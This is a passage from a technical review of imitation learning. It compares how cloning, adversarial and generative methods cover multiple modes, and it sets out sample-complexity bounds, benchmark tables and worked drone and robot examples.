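On the two-mode problem, the two measures together distinguish averaging from collapse. The squared-error network averaged the modes, capturing neither on nearly every input, while the EBGAN collapsed to exactly one mode on nearly every input. The conditional GAN captured both modes on 65% of inputs, and its average of 1.64 modes means that it captured one on almost all the rest, so it dropped modes rather than averaging them. The standard deviation is large because the runs differed widely. The GAN reproduced both branches in some runs but only one branch in at least one other.

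The three-mode scores need more care because the average of the three lines is 0, which is itself one of the lines, so the squared-error network gets credit for a mode it found by averaging. Near the origin, all three lines lie within the tolerance of 0. If the test inputs are evenly spaced, this happens for six inputs in 100, which accounts for the squared-error network's 6.0%. The conditional GAN's 9.2% is therefore hardly better than answering 0 every time. Ten samples from a perfect model would still miss one of the three lines on about 5% of inputs, so the mixture density network did as well as this test can measure.

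The coverage of EBGAN-MDN, which Li, Barth and colleagues present as the best of the six, seems to come from the mixture and its likelihood loss. The EBGAN alone covered almost nothing, while the mixture density network alone covered as much as EBGAN-MDN on the first problem and more on the second, with far less variation between runs. Adding the adversarial part did bring the overall distribution slightly closer to the true one on both problems, as measured by KL divergence.

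The comparison also favours the mixtures in one respect, because they had two bell curves for the two-mode problem and four for the three-mode problem, while the conditional GAN had no information about the number of modes. Li, Barth and colleagues acknowledge that a user of the mixtures has to know roughly how many modes to expect. The GAN's results also come from one set of training settings, and GANs are sensitive to those.

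### Robot tasks where one mode is enough

The same six models then learned four simulated robot tasks. Two are inverse kinematics problems, in which the model must find joint angles that put the tip of an arm at a given point. A two-link arm can usually reach a point with its elbow bent either way, but the average of the two poses does not reach it. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and in Block Push it pushes two blocks into two zones in either order.

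| Success rate | Two-link arm | Six-joint arm | Push-T | Block Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Implicit cloning | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Mixture density network | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Conditional GAN | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| EBGAN | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EBGAN-MDN | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

(Averages over 50 starting conditions, published without error bars.)

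The conditional GAN beat the mixture density network at inverse kinematics and lost to it on both pushing tasks. The EBGAN got the best scores at inverse kinematics, though it had kept only one branch of the curve in the toy problem. Either elbow pose counts as a success, so a model that produces only one of them is not penalised. Li, Barth and colleagues did not measure coverage on the robot tasks, and the success rates can't show whether the EBGAN collapsed there.

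The mixture density network's weaker results at inverse kinematics may come from its bell curves. A random sample from a bell curve is usually slightly off its centre, and these tasks need precise angles. A GAN's generator adds no such noise to its output.

### Where collapse comes from

Mode collapse could come from the divergence being minimized, the adversarial training of two networks, or, in GAIL, the reinforcement learning step. The conditional GAN dropped modes on the toy problems, which involve no reinforcement learning, so that step isn't necessary for collapse.

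The divergence can't be the whole explanation either. Every f-divergence has the same best solution if the generator can match the data, and this generator produced both branches in some runs. All the runs used the same loss, so the differences between them must come from how training went from different random starts.

The EBGAN's collapse has a simpler cause. Its generator minimises the energy of its outputs, and nothing in that loss encourages variety, so it can minimise the loss perfectly by producing the single lowest-energy output every time. In Finn and colleagues' derivation, the policy minimises its cost minus its entropy, but the EBGAN's loss has no entropy term.

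Reinforcement learning can still add to the problem. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that picks one outcome and receives a fixed reward for it. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let its advantage $a_i$ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If the probabilities come from a softmax (the usual way of turning a network's scores into probabilities) and training follows the gradient exactly, then

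$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so common outcomes get larger updates. Suppose the drone passes left on 50% of flights, passes right on 30% and crashes on 20%, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for crashing. The average reward is 0.8, so passing on either side has an advantage of 0.2. The left update is therefore larger by $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and passing left becomes more likely relative to passing right, although both earn the same reward. This shift slows as crashes become rare, but it never reverses.

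Sinha and colleagues say collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation supports this only while some outcome with a lower reward remains. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change.

One remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the current batch. This provably makes the policy settle on outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In tests, a language model had to propose causal graphs, block structures and logical formulas for problems with known lists of valid answers. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the corrected reward raised the share of valid answers the model recovered from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 9.5% to 61% for logical formulas.

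None of these experiments involved imitation, and GAIL's reward is not fixed. If the pilot goes left half the time and the learner 60% of the time, an optimal discriminator gives a GAIL reward of 0.61 for left and 0.81 for right, which pushes the learner back toward an even split. This correction works only while the discriminator reflects the learner's current behaviour. If it last trained when the learner went left 40% of the time, the two rewards are swapped, and the policy moves further to the left. Reinforcement learning could therefore lose a mode because the discriminator lags behind the policy.

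The corrected reward has the same form, $p/q$, as the forward-KL reward for imitation. The forward-KL reward is therefore a natural candidate for keeping modes in adversarial imitation, although Sinha and colleagues didn't test it there.

### InfoGAIL's latent code

Most methods for improving GAIL's mode coverage give the policy an extra input, a latent code $c$, which is sampled at the start of each run and stays fixed throughout. One code could mean "pass the tree on the left" and another "pass the tree on the right". Keeping the code fixed also lets the policy stay to one side past several trees in a row.

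Adding the input isn't enough, because the policy can ignore it. Li, Song and Ermon therefore train another network, $Q$, to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and they reward the policy for making the code easy to guess. Their extra term is

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) \le I(c; \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H(c)$ is the entropy of the codes, and $I(c;\tau)$ is the *mutual information* between code and trajectory, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. InfoGAIL subtracts $\lambda_1 L_I$ from the objective that the policy minimises. In practice, $Q$ predicts the code from a single state-action pair, because processing whole trajectories of images would take too much computation.

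With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the drone flies the same way under both codes, the best guess gives each code a probability of one half, and $L_I$ is 0. If the drone always flies left under one code and right under the other, $L_I$ reaches 0.69.

The term encourages codes that are easy to tell apart, whatever the expert's proportions. Suppose the pilot goes left 70% of the time. To match that with two equally likely codes, the drone would have to go left every time under one code and 40% of the time under the other. The mutual information is then only 0.27. Giving each code its own side raises it to 0.69 but makes the drone go left on half its flights, so the new term works against the discriminator. Li, Song and Ermon assume the proportions of the codes are known before training.

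In the first InfoGAIL experiment, an expert moved around a plane in three different circles, and InfoGAIL learned one circle per code. GAIL, with the same code as an input but no mutual-information term, produced roughly circular paths but didn't separate the three. In the driving simulator, InfoGAIL learned from 80 demonstrations of overtaking, and one of its two codes produced passing on the left and the other passing on the right.

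Li, Song and Ermon suggest that plain GAIL blended the two kinds of demonstration because its discriminator receives single state-action pairs. A car that overtakes on the right and then swings left can match many of the pairs from both kinds, even though no human drove that way.

Without any labels, $Q$ also correctly sorted 81.9% of the human drivers' state-action pairs by side, compared with 55.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method, and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. This accuracy measures how well $Q$ recognises the modes, while the evidence that the policy reproduces them is a set of plotted trajectories.

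### Joining an autoencoder to GAIL

Wang and colleagues get their codes from the demonstrations. They first train a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a whole demonstration into a short vector, $z$, and its decoder uses $z$ and the current state to reproduce the expert's actions. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, so this first stage is a form of behaviour cloning. It copied many styles of walking, but the simulated bodies fell over too easily.

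The second stage is GAIL with a discriminator that also receives $z$. The reward becomes $-\log(1-D(s,a \mid z))$, so each demonstration has its own reward function. If the encoder and discriminator are optimal, the policy minimises

$$\int p(z)\, JS\big(p(\cdot \mid z),\, G(\cdot \mid z)\big)\, dz$$

where $p(\cdot \mid z)$ is the expert's behaviour for that code and $G(\cdot \mid z)$ is the learner's. If $z$ already settles which side of the tree to take, each of these distributions has only one mode, and it no longer matters much whether JS covers modes or seeks them. A learner that always went left would do badly on every code taken from a right-hand flight.

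Wang and colleagues trained 60 controllers for a two-legged walker, with different speeds and some odd gaits, and recorded 1,200 demonstrations. They had the learner imitate 660 of the demonstrations and compared its average speeds with the demonstrated ones. The learner matched those speeds more closely with the adversarial stage than with the autoencoder alone. This test partly measures coverage, because a learner that had dropped a speed would miss every demonstration at that speed. There is no matching figure for plain GAIL, which has no input specifying which demonstration to follow. The adversarial stage also made a simulated humanoid with 56 controlled joints fall much less often.

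### Self-organising generative models

Vahabpour and colleagues do without an encoder. For each demonstration, they try several codes, find the one under which the policy's actions come closest to the recorded ones, and train the policy only with that code. The loss is

$$L_{SOG} = \sum_{i} \min_z \sum_t \big\| f_\theta(s_{i,t}, z) - a_{i,t} \big\|^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the policy and $i$ runs over the demonstrations. Suppose the drone has two codes, and before training one gives a steering command of −0.1 and the other +0.1. Every left-hand flight is closer to the first, and every right-hand flight to the second. Training then moves the first to −1 and the second to +1. This is still squared error, but each code averages only over the flights assigned to it, much as k-means does with its clusters.

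This alone is a cloning method, closely related to maximum likelihood. To make it more robust, Vahabpour and colleagues also add the loss to GAIL's. They compared both versions with InfoGAIL and with Wang and colleagues' hybrid:

| Task (number of modes) | Self-organising, cloning | Self-organising, with GAIL | InfoGAIL | Autoencoder and GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (3) | 992 | 986 | 766 | 912 | 998 |
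| Ant, directions (2) | 1,165 | 1,101 | 221 | −385 | 1,069 |
| Ant, directions (6) | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | −573 | 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah, directions (2) | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 84 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid, directions (6) | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 6,207 |
| Walker, speeds (6) | 1,915 | 1,699 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, speeds (6) | 2,222 | 2,015 | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,230 |

(Average total rewards from the best training iteration.)

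Each mode in these tasks has its own reward function, and the scoring pairs each code with one mode, so a policy scores well only if different codes reproduce different modes. Behavioural cloning with a well-chosen code, which uses no discriminator, did best on six of the seven tasks.

GAIL helped when conditions changed. Vahabpour and colleagues switched the code mid-run, so that the four-legged Ant had to turn in a direction it had never turned in the demonstrations. The cloned Ant often toppled on sharp turns, while the version with GAIL managed all six directions. When the researchers replaced 20% of the actions with random ones, policies that relied more on the cloning loss did worse on several tasks.

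InfoGAIL's low scores may be partly due to the experimental set-up. All the adversarial methods started from a cloned policy, but InfoGAIL has no way to assign codes to demonstrations during cloning, so Vahabpour and colleagues gave it random ones. This would have taught the policy to ignore its code before adversarial training began. InfoGAIL scored 766 out of 1,000 on the circles task, which it had solved in its original paper.

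### IMLE Policy

Rana and colleagues apply a similar nearest-match loss to a generator with random noise as its input, like that of a conditional GAN. IMLE stands for implicit maximum likelihood estimation. For each recorded action sequence, the policy generates $m$ candidates from different noise values, and training pulls the nearest one towards the recording:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\ldots,z_m}\Big[\min_{j}\; d\big(a_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i, z_j)\big)\Big]$$

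Here $o_i$ is the observation and $d$ is the ordinary distance between two action sequences. A GAN's generator loss averages over generated samples, so it doesn't directly penalize a generator for leaving out right turns. The IMLE loss averages over recordings instead, so every recorded right turn with no candidate nearby increases it.

The loss doesn't train noise values that never produce the nearest candidate, so their actions could be poor. Rana and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding candidates that are already very close to the recording, so that others get trained. The loss also only weakly constrains how often the generator chooses each action. With 20 candidates, a generator that turns right 10% of the time still produces at least one right turn in 88% of batches.

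A policy that covers both modes has to stick to one once it has started. If the drone draws fresh noise at every replanning step, it may begin to pass left, then switch to the right and hit the tree. IMLE Policy therefore generates a batch of plans and picks the one closest to the unfinished part of the previous plan. Occasionally it picks at random instead, so that it doesn't stay committed to a bad plan.

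Rana and colleagues report that their policy needs 38% less data on average than diffusion and single-step flow policies to perform similarly. It generates an action in a single pass, which cuts computing time by 97.3% compared with a standard diffusion policy. In their plots of Push-T, it keeps pushing to both sides of the T even near an edge. Most demonstrations there go to the closer side, and the diffusion policy tends to favour one side.

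### Diversity and success on D3IL

Jia and colleagues built their benchmark, D3IL, to measure success and diversity together. People controlled a simulated robot arm through five tasks, each with a known list of solutions. In Avoiding, the arm has to pass six obstacles, which it can do in 24 ways. In Pushing, it has to move two blocks into two zones, in one of four ways. Jia and colleagues tested 11 cloning methods, none of them adversarial. These are six of them:

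| Policy | Avoiding: success | Avoiding: entropy | Pushing: success | Pushing: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformer | 83% ± 41 | 0 | 86% | 0 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE-ACT) | 85% | 0.22 | 95% | 0.07 |
| Implicit cloning | 76% | 0.85 | 57% | 0.82 |
| Clustered actions (BeT) | 75% | 0.84 | 72% | 0.79 |
| Diffusion, single actions (DDPM-GPT) | 93% | 0.90 | 85% | 0.86 |
| Diffusion, action sequences (DDPM-ACT) | 90% | 0.86 | 92% | 0.86 |

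(Means over six training runs, with the exact state as input.)

The diffusion policies combined high success with high diversity. The autoencoder had the best success rate in Pushing but nearly always used the same solution from a given start. Both methods maximise a bound on the likelihood, so likelihood-based training doesn't guarantee mode coverage.

Five perfect runs and one complete failure would produce the deterministic transformer's ±41 in Avoiding. Every attempt starts from the same position, so a deterministic policy repeats the same path and either always succeeds or always fails.

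A diffusion policy's sampling method also affects its diversity. In the claw-machine game, Pearce and colleagues added denoising steps at the end of sampling. This removed stray actions and kept both modes, but reduced the variety within each. They also tried classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow their prompts more closely. Guidance made the policy favour actions specific to the current observation, so the policy sometimes chose less common actions over more likely ones.

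High coverage doesn't reliably go with high success. On D3IL's four-block sorting task, the autoencoder succeeded 57% of the time with an entropy of 0.11, while the most successful diffusion policy succeeded 34% of the time with an entropy of 0.37. The collapsed policy on Datres and colleagues' surgical task also did well. But coverage is essential when the goal is variety. In a drug-discovery test with a fixed budget of 10,000 evaluations, training with Sinha and colleagues' corrected reward produced 1,580 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 418 for an established method.

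Coverage might also help when the expert's usual route is unavailable. If a fallen branch blocks the left side of the tree, a drone that has kept both modes can still pass on the right. These benchmarks don't block routes during testing, so a policy has little chance to benefit from the alternatives it has learned.

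## How many demonstrations each approach needs

Every demonstration takes an expert's time, and every practice run takes computing power or, outside a simulator, risks a crash. Researchers therefore compare approaches by how many demonstrations, $n$, and practice runs, $K$, a learner needs to bring the *imitation gap* below some small $\epsilon$. This gap is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. It doesn't measure mode coverage, so a drone that always passes the tree on the left has no gap if both sides earn the same reward.

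### Cloning whole flights

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite list of $N_\pi$ policies that includes the expert's.

Earlier analyses counted a clone's mistakes step by step. Foster and colleagues instead compare the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to whole trajectories, $p(\tau)$ and $q(\tau)$, using the squared Hellinger distance:

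$$D_H^2 = \sum_\tau \Big(\sqrt{p(\tau)} - \sqrt{q(\tau)}\Big)^2$$

This is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that maximises the likelihood satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(N_\pi/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound also limits mode collapse. If the pilot passes on each side half the time, a drone that always goes left is at a distance of at least 0.586 from the pilot. With a million candidate policies and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound drops below 0.586 at 58 flights, so cloning is unlikely to produce such a drone from then on. The bound no longer applies if the pilot's policy isn't among the candidates, as when every candidate is a single bell curve.

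If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the gap is at most $4R$ times this distance, where $R$ is the most reward a run can earn. Foster and colleagues combine the two bounds into

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{8R\log(2N_\pi/\delta)}{n}$$

Suppose a flight scores 1 for getting through the wood and 0 for crashing. With the same million policies and 5% risk, the gap is at most $140/n$. About 1,400 flights guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the pilot's, and 14,000 guarantee one within 1 point. With a trillion policies, the 10-point guarantee still needs only about 2,500 flights.

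These figures show how the requirement scales, but they are not practical estimates of how many flights to record. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ policies. With that many policies, the formula gives about 1.8 billion flights for the same 10 points. Foster and colleagues also have versions of the formula for infinite lists, which measure complexity less crudely.

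### Why longer runs need not cost more

The length of the flight does not appear in the bound. The reason is easiest to see if every policy on the list is deterministic. Suppose one of them would depart from the pilot's actions at least once on 10% of the pilot's flights. The chance that it matches 100 recorded flights is $0.9^{100}$, about 0.003%, however long the flights are. A policy that matches all the recordings therefore probably departs from the pilot on few flights, and on each of those it loses at most the whole reward, $R$.

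The pilot is in control on those flights, whereas the clone has to fly by itself. But until the clone's choice of action first differs from the pilot's, both visit the same states. The chance that their choices differ at least once is therefore the same whoever is flying.

The quadratic growth that Ross and colleagues found assumes a fixed error rate per step. With a fixed number $n$ of recordings, the error rate can fall as flights get longer, because each flight contains more steps to learn from. If the rate is about $1/(nT)$ for flights of $T$ steps, the learner's total performance falls short of the expert's by $T^2$ times that in the worst case, or $T/n$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the flight.

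Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With total reward kept on a fixed scale, the gap between the clone and the expert didn't grow as runs got longer, and in the game it shrank slightly.

The argument holds only if the policy applies the same rule at every step. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, $\log N_\pi$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic dependence on $T$ returns. The 2020 lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concerns policies of this kind. DAgger's extra labels help with these policies, as long as the expert can recover from a wrong action. But nearly all neural network policies reuse the same weights at every step.

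No interactive method can improve on cloning's rate for every problem, though interaction can help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every algorithm has an expected gap of at least a constant times $T/n$. This holds even if the learner can practise, can query the expert and knows exactly how its actions change the state.

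### Experts who vary their actions

The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$ if the expert is deterministic, but can grow with $1/\epsilon^2$ if the expert acts at random. Suppose the pilot chooses between two routes at random and only the left one earns a reward. To match the pilot's average reward, the learner has to estimate how often the pilot goes left. If the pilot goes left half the time, an estimate from $n$ flights is typically off by $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 therefore takes 25 flights, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500.

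Foster and colleagues' bound for this case is roughly

$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log N_\pi}{n}} + \frac{R\log N_\pi}{n}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward, added up over the run. If both sides of the tree are equally good, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the faster rate applies again, even though the pilot's actions vary. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, $\sigma^2$ is as large as $T^2$, so the number of demonstrations needed grows with $T^2$ for every algorithm, interactive or not.

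### What adversarial methods guarantee

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) gives comparable guarantees for a method called MB-AIL. In each round, MB-AIL runs its current policy, then adjusts a reward function to favour the demonstrations over all the runs so far. It also uses those runs to determine which models of the environment are plausible. It then picks the policy and plausible model that together give the highest predicted reward. This optimism sends the learner to states it has little data on. OPT-AIL, a method from 2024, also explores optimistically, but without a model of the environment.

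*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these rates with those of behavioural cloning and introduces a new method, Dually Regularized AIL.

| Method | Expert | What $\epsilon$ measures | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Deterministic | Imitation gap | $\log N_\pi / \epsilon$ | None |
| Cloning | Any | Imitation gap | $\sigma^2 \log N_\pi / \epsilon^2$ | None |
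| OPT-AIL | Any | Imitation gap | $\log N_r / \epsilon^2$ | Order $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | Any | Imitation gap | $v \log N_r / \epsilon^2$ | Order $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Dually Regularized AIL | Any | Regularised gap | Order $1/\epsilon$ | Order $1/\epsilon$ |

(Constants and smaller terms are left out, and the first four rows scale the total reward to at most 1. $N_r$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $v$ is the variance of the expert's total reward.)

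The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of candidate policies, $N_\pi$, for cloning and with the number of candidate rewards, $N_r$, for the adversarial methods. If the designers already know that the reward depends on two or three features, $N_r$ is small and the adversarial methods need fewer demonstrations. With only one candidate reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. But when the reward is a large neural network, as in GAIL, there is no obvious reason for $N_r$ to be smaller than $N_\pi$.

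Cloning needs fewer demonstrations if the expert is deterministic and the environment is random. For example, if a pilot always responds to a gust in the same way and gusts hit half of all flights, cloning only has to learn the response. An adversarial method also tries to match how often the drone is in each state, and in 25 recorded flights the share with gusts is typically off by 10 percentage points. Li, Zhou and Zhang find that cloning then needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations, while MB-AIL needs $1/\epsilon^2$. They also prove that on their hardest problems every algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations, however much it practises.

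The last row of the table appears to contradict this only because it measures something else. Zhou and colleagues penalise the policy for deviating from a reference policy and the reward function for large values. Their guarantee concerns the gap that remains after subtracting these penalties.

A one-step example shows how much the reward penalty alone changes the scale of the gap. The pilot goes left and right equally often, and the learner goes left 60% of the time. If rewards can range from −1 to 1, the largest ordinary gap is 0.2. With a standard-strength penalty on squared rewards ($\alpha=1$, weighted equally between pilot and learner), the largest gap is only 0.02. If the learner improves to 51%, the ordinary gap falls tenfold, to 0.02, but the penalised gap falls a hundredfold, to 0.0002. A rate of $1/\epsilon$ for the penalised gap therefore corresponds here to $1/\epsilon^2$ for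 the ordinary one. Zhou and colleagues say their result complements the lower bounds for ordinary imitation, and they note that the success of cloning rules out any claim that practice is always necessary.

### Why the early benchmarks favoured adversarial methods

None of these guarantees gives adversarial methods a general advantage, yet GAIL beat cloning by a wide margin on walking and running tasks with few demonstrations. This is consistent with the bounds, because with so few demonstrations the bound for cloning is larger than the total reward, and even a clone that fails completely satisfies it. Still, something about those experiments must have favoured GAIL.

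One candidate is the structure of the tasks. Xu and colleagues, who analysed adversarial imitation with few demonstrations, point out that a walking robot that falls can't get up again. They trained a clone and an adversarial learner on a single demonstration of Hopper, the one-legged robot, and varied the length of the run:

| Steps per run | Gap, cloning | Gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
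| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

(Averages over five training runs. A negative gap means the learner beat the expert.)

Cloning did fine over 100 steps but fell far behind over 1,000. Even with ten demonstrations, its gap at 1,000 steps was 1,397. Xu and colleagues prove that for tasks in which every wrong action leads to an inescapable bad state, the adversarial gap never exceeds a constant, however long the run.

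A test of the theory used a small task with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. After one demonstration of 1,000 steps, cloning lost 998.9 of the 1,000 available points, and the adversarial method lost 0.7. But cloning had to learn a separate rule for each step, and the demonstration showed only one state per step, so the clone guessed in the other 18 good states. It chose correctly about 53% of the time and survived for about one step on average, which accounts for the 998.9 points lost. A single rule for the whole run would have solved the task, because the demonstration passes through each good state about 50 times. The example therefore exaggerates how badly an ordinary cloned network would do.

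GAIL also beat cloning by a wide margin on HalfCheetah, where the simulator doesn't end a run when the robot tips over, so falling can't explain all of GAIL's lead.

A second possibility is that the learner can't copy the expert. Foster and colleagues' main results assume that the expert's policy is on the learner's list. If the pilot takes turns too tight for the learner's drone, cloning still fits those turns as closely as it can, even if the drone then fails to get through the wood. A learner that practises can instead look for the best flight it is capable of. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies this problem in methods that speed up practice by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. These starts help little if the learner can't continue as the expert would. Starting it in a wider range of states, including those the best achievable policy would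 visit, worked better.

This matters when the experts are human, because they may have more skill or information than the robot. It probably matters less for the early benchmarks, whose experts were programs trained on the same simulated tasks. Practice does not always solve the learner's problem, as Christiano's example of the unreachable star shows.

The most direct evidence concerns how researchers sampled the demonstrations. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the usual method, which keeps every twentieth step, reducing a run of about 1,000 steps to about 50. Four demonstrations sampled this way contain a fifth as much data as one complete run.

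The guarantee for cloning assumes that every step of each run is recorded. If only every twentieth step is recorded, and a policy would make one mistake on a flight, the recording has a 5% chance of including the step where the mistake happens, so cloning can need up to 20 times as many flights to rule that policy out. An adversarial learner is missing the same data, but it can practise to find out which actions lead from one recorded state towards the next.

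*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* used Ho and Ermon's demonstrations and found that cloning usually failed with one but matched the expert with ten. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li and colleagues needed only one complete run to clone the expert closely. In their tests, the adversarial method ValueDICE also did well on complete runs but failed on subsampled ones.

Adversarial methods differ in how well they tolerate missing steps in the demonstrations. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), keeping only one step in ten lowered the new method's average score on four tasks from 99.1 to 96.3. IQ-Learn, an older method, averaged 19.5 on the same thinned data.

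Some of the advantage may survive all this. Li, Zhou and Zhang gave every method 64 expert trajectories, far more than Ho and Ermon used for Hopper and Walker, though fewer than they used for Humanoid:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

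(Average total rewards over three training runs.)

Cloning came last on every task. Its Hopper score is hard to reconcile with clones that nearly matched the expert after training on one complete run, so results seem to depend a good deal on how carefully each group trains its clone. On Humanoid, the three adversarial methods had the same demonstrations but got very different results. The difference must come from how they used the demonstrations and their practice, and MB-AIL is the only one of the three that learns a model of the environment.

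### Pretraining the policy and the reward together

Cloning needs no practice, but *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* reported that cloning first and then switching to adversarial training saves little, because the policy gets worse as soon as the adversarial stage begins. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reward function, which starts out random, so the first updates train an already good policy on a meaningless reward.

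Their remedy is to take the first reward from the clone as well:

$$r^1(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s)$$

To justify this, they assume that the expert acts as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, preferring actions with higher expected reward but with some randomness. If $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, including a bonus for randomness, then

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s,a) - V(s) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

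where $r$ is the expert's true reward and $s'$ is the next state. When these terms are added up over a run, the $-V$ at each step cancels the $+V$ from the step before, on average. Only the value of the starting state is left, and no policy can change that. So the log-probability ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and nobody has to recover the true reward itself.

If the pilot goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, a perfect clone gives rewards of −0.36 for left and −1.20 for right. These differ by 0.85, the same difference as in the cost function that Finn and colleagues' discriminator would learn.

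Xu, Chen and colleagues prove that this shrinks the error from the initial reward as $n$ and $K$ grow. But their bound includes a factor $C$, the largest ratio of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If the clone drifts to a place where the pilot never flies, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. They argue that the reward stays accurate near the expert's states even if the clone drifts, since it scores one action at a time, but far from those states the score is a guess. Pretraining the reward doesn't change the part of the bound that depends only on the number of demonstrations, so the method reduces the practice needed but not the demonstrations.

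In three training runs on each of eight simulated control tasks, the method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods. On four of the tasks, it came close to the expert's performance with much less practice. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks.

### A learned teacher in place of the expert

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood-based model throughout adversarial training. Its method, FA-OPD, trains a flow model as a teacher and a simple Gaussian policy as its student. Only the student acts in the environment during training and is used afterwards.

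The teacher learns to model state-action pairs under two labels, one for the expert's and one for the student's. For each pair the student produces, its modelling error under each label measures how badly the pair fits. The reward is the error under the student label minus the error under the expert label, divided by 0.1. If a pair has an error of 0.2 as expert data and 0.3 as student data, it earns a reward of 1. The teacher also generates an expert-like action in each state the student visits, and training pulls the student's action towards it:

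$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|a - a_{\text{teacher}}\|^2\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the student's parameters and $\beta$ is the weight of the second term, which works like DAgger with a model in place of the expert. A real expert knows what to do off the track, but the teacher learned expert actions only from the recordings, so its guidance is least reliable where the student most needs it. Wan and colleagues found that a moderate $\beta$ worked better than zero or a very large value.

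On six simulated tasks, FA-OPD had the best final results on all but one, a navigation task whose demonstrations already covered the route. On Walker, they also varied the quality of the demonstrations:

| Expert's reward | Diffusion policy | Flow policy | FA-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 247 | 218 | 99 |
| 1,966 | 1,270 | 1,342 | 2,093 |
| 2,662 | 1,710 | 1,579 | 2,618 |
| 4,654 | 1,815 | 1,747 | 4,061 |
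| 5,357 | 2,091 | 2,014 | 4,287 |

(Averages over four training runs.)

With a competent expert, FA-OPD scored about twice as high as the cloned policies from the same demonstrations. With a very poor expert it did worse than both, probably because the demonstrations gave the teacher too little to build a useful reward from. In the third row FA-OPD fell slightly short of the expert, and in the second its lead of 127 is well within the spread between training runs (312), although Wan and colleagues say it surpassed the expert in both.

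FA-OPD also handled unfamiliar starting positions and goals better. When a simulated hand had to rotate an object, FA-OPD succeeded more than 95% of the time, even with positions up to 1.5 times as varied as in the demonstrations. GAIL's success rate fell from about 91% to nearly 50% with only a little extra variation.

The diffusion and flow policies in these tests learned only from the demonstrations, while FA-OPD also practised for up to 10 million steps on a task. Its lead shows what practice can add to a fixed set of demonstrations, though this much practice is easy in a simulator and much harder with a real robot. FA-OPD's student also draws its actions from a single bell curve, and Wan and colleagues intend it to settle on one of the expert's strategies, so it gains reward but lacks the variety that the flow teacher has learned.

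## Stability of adversarial training

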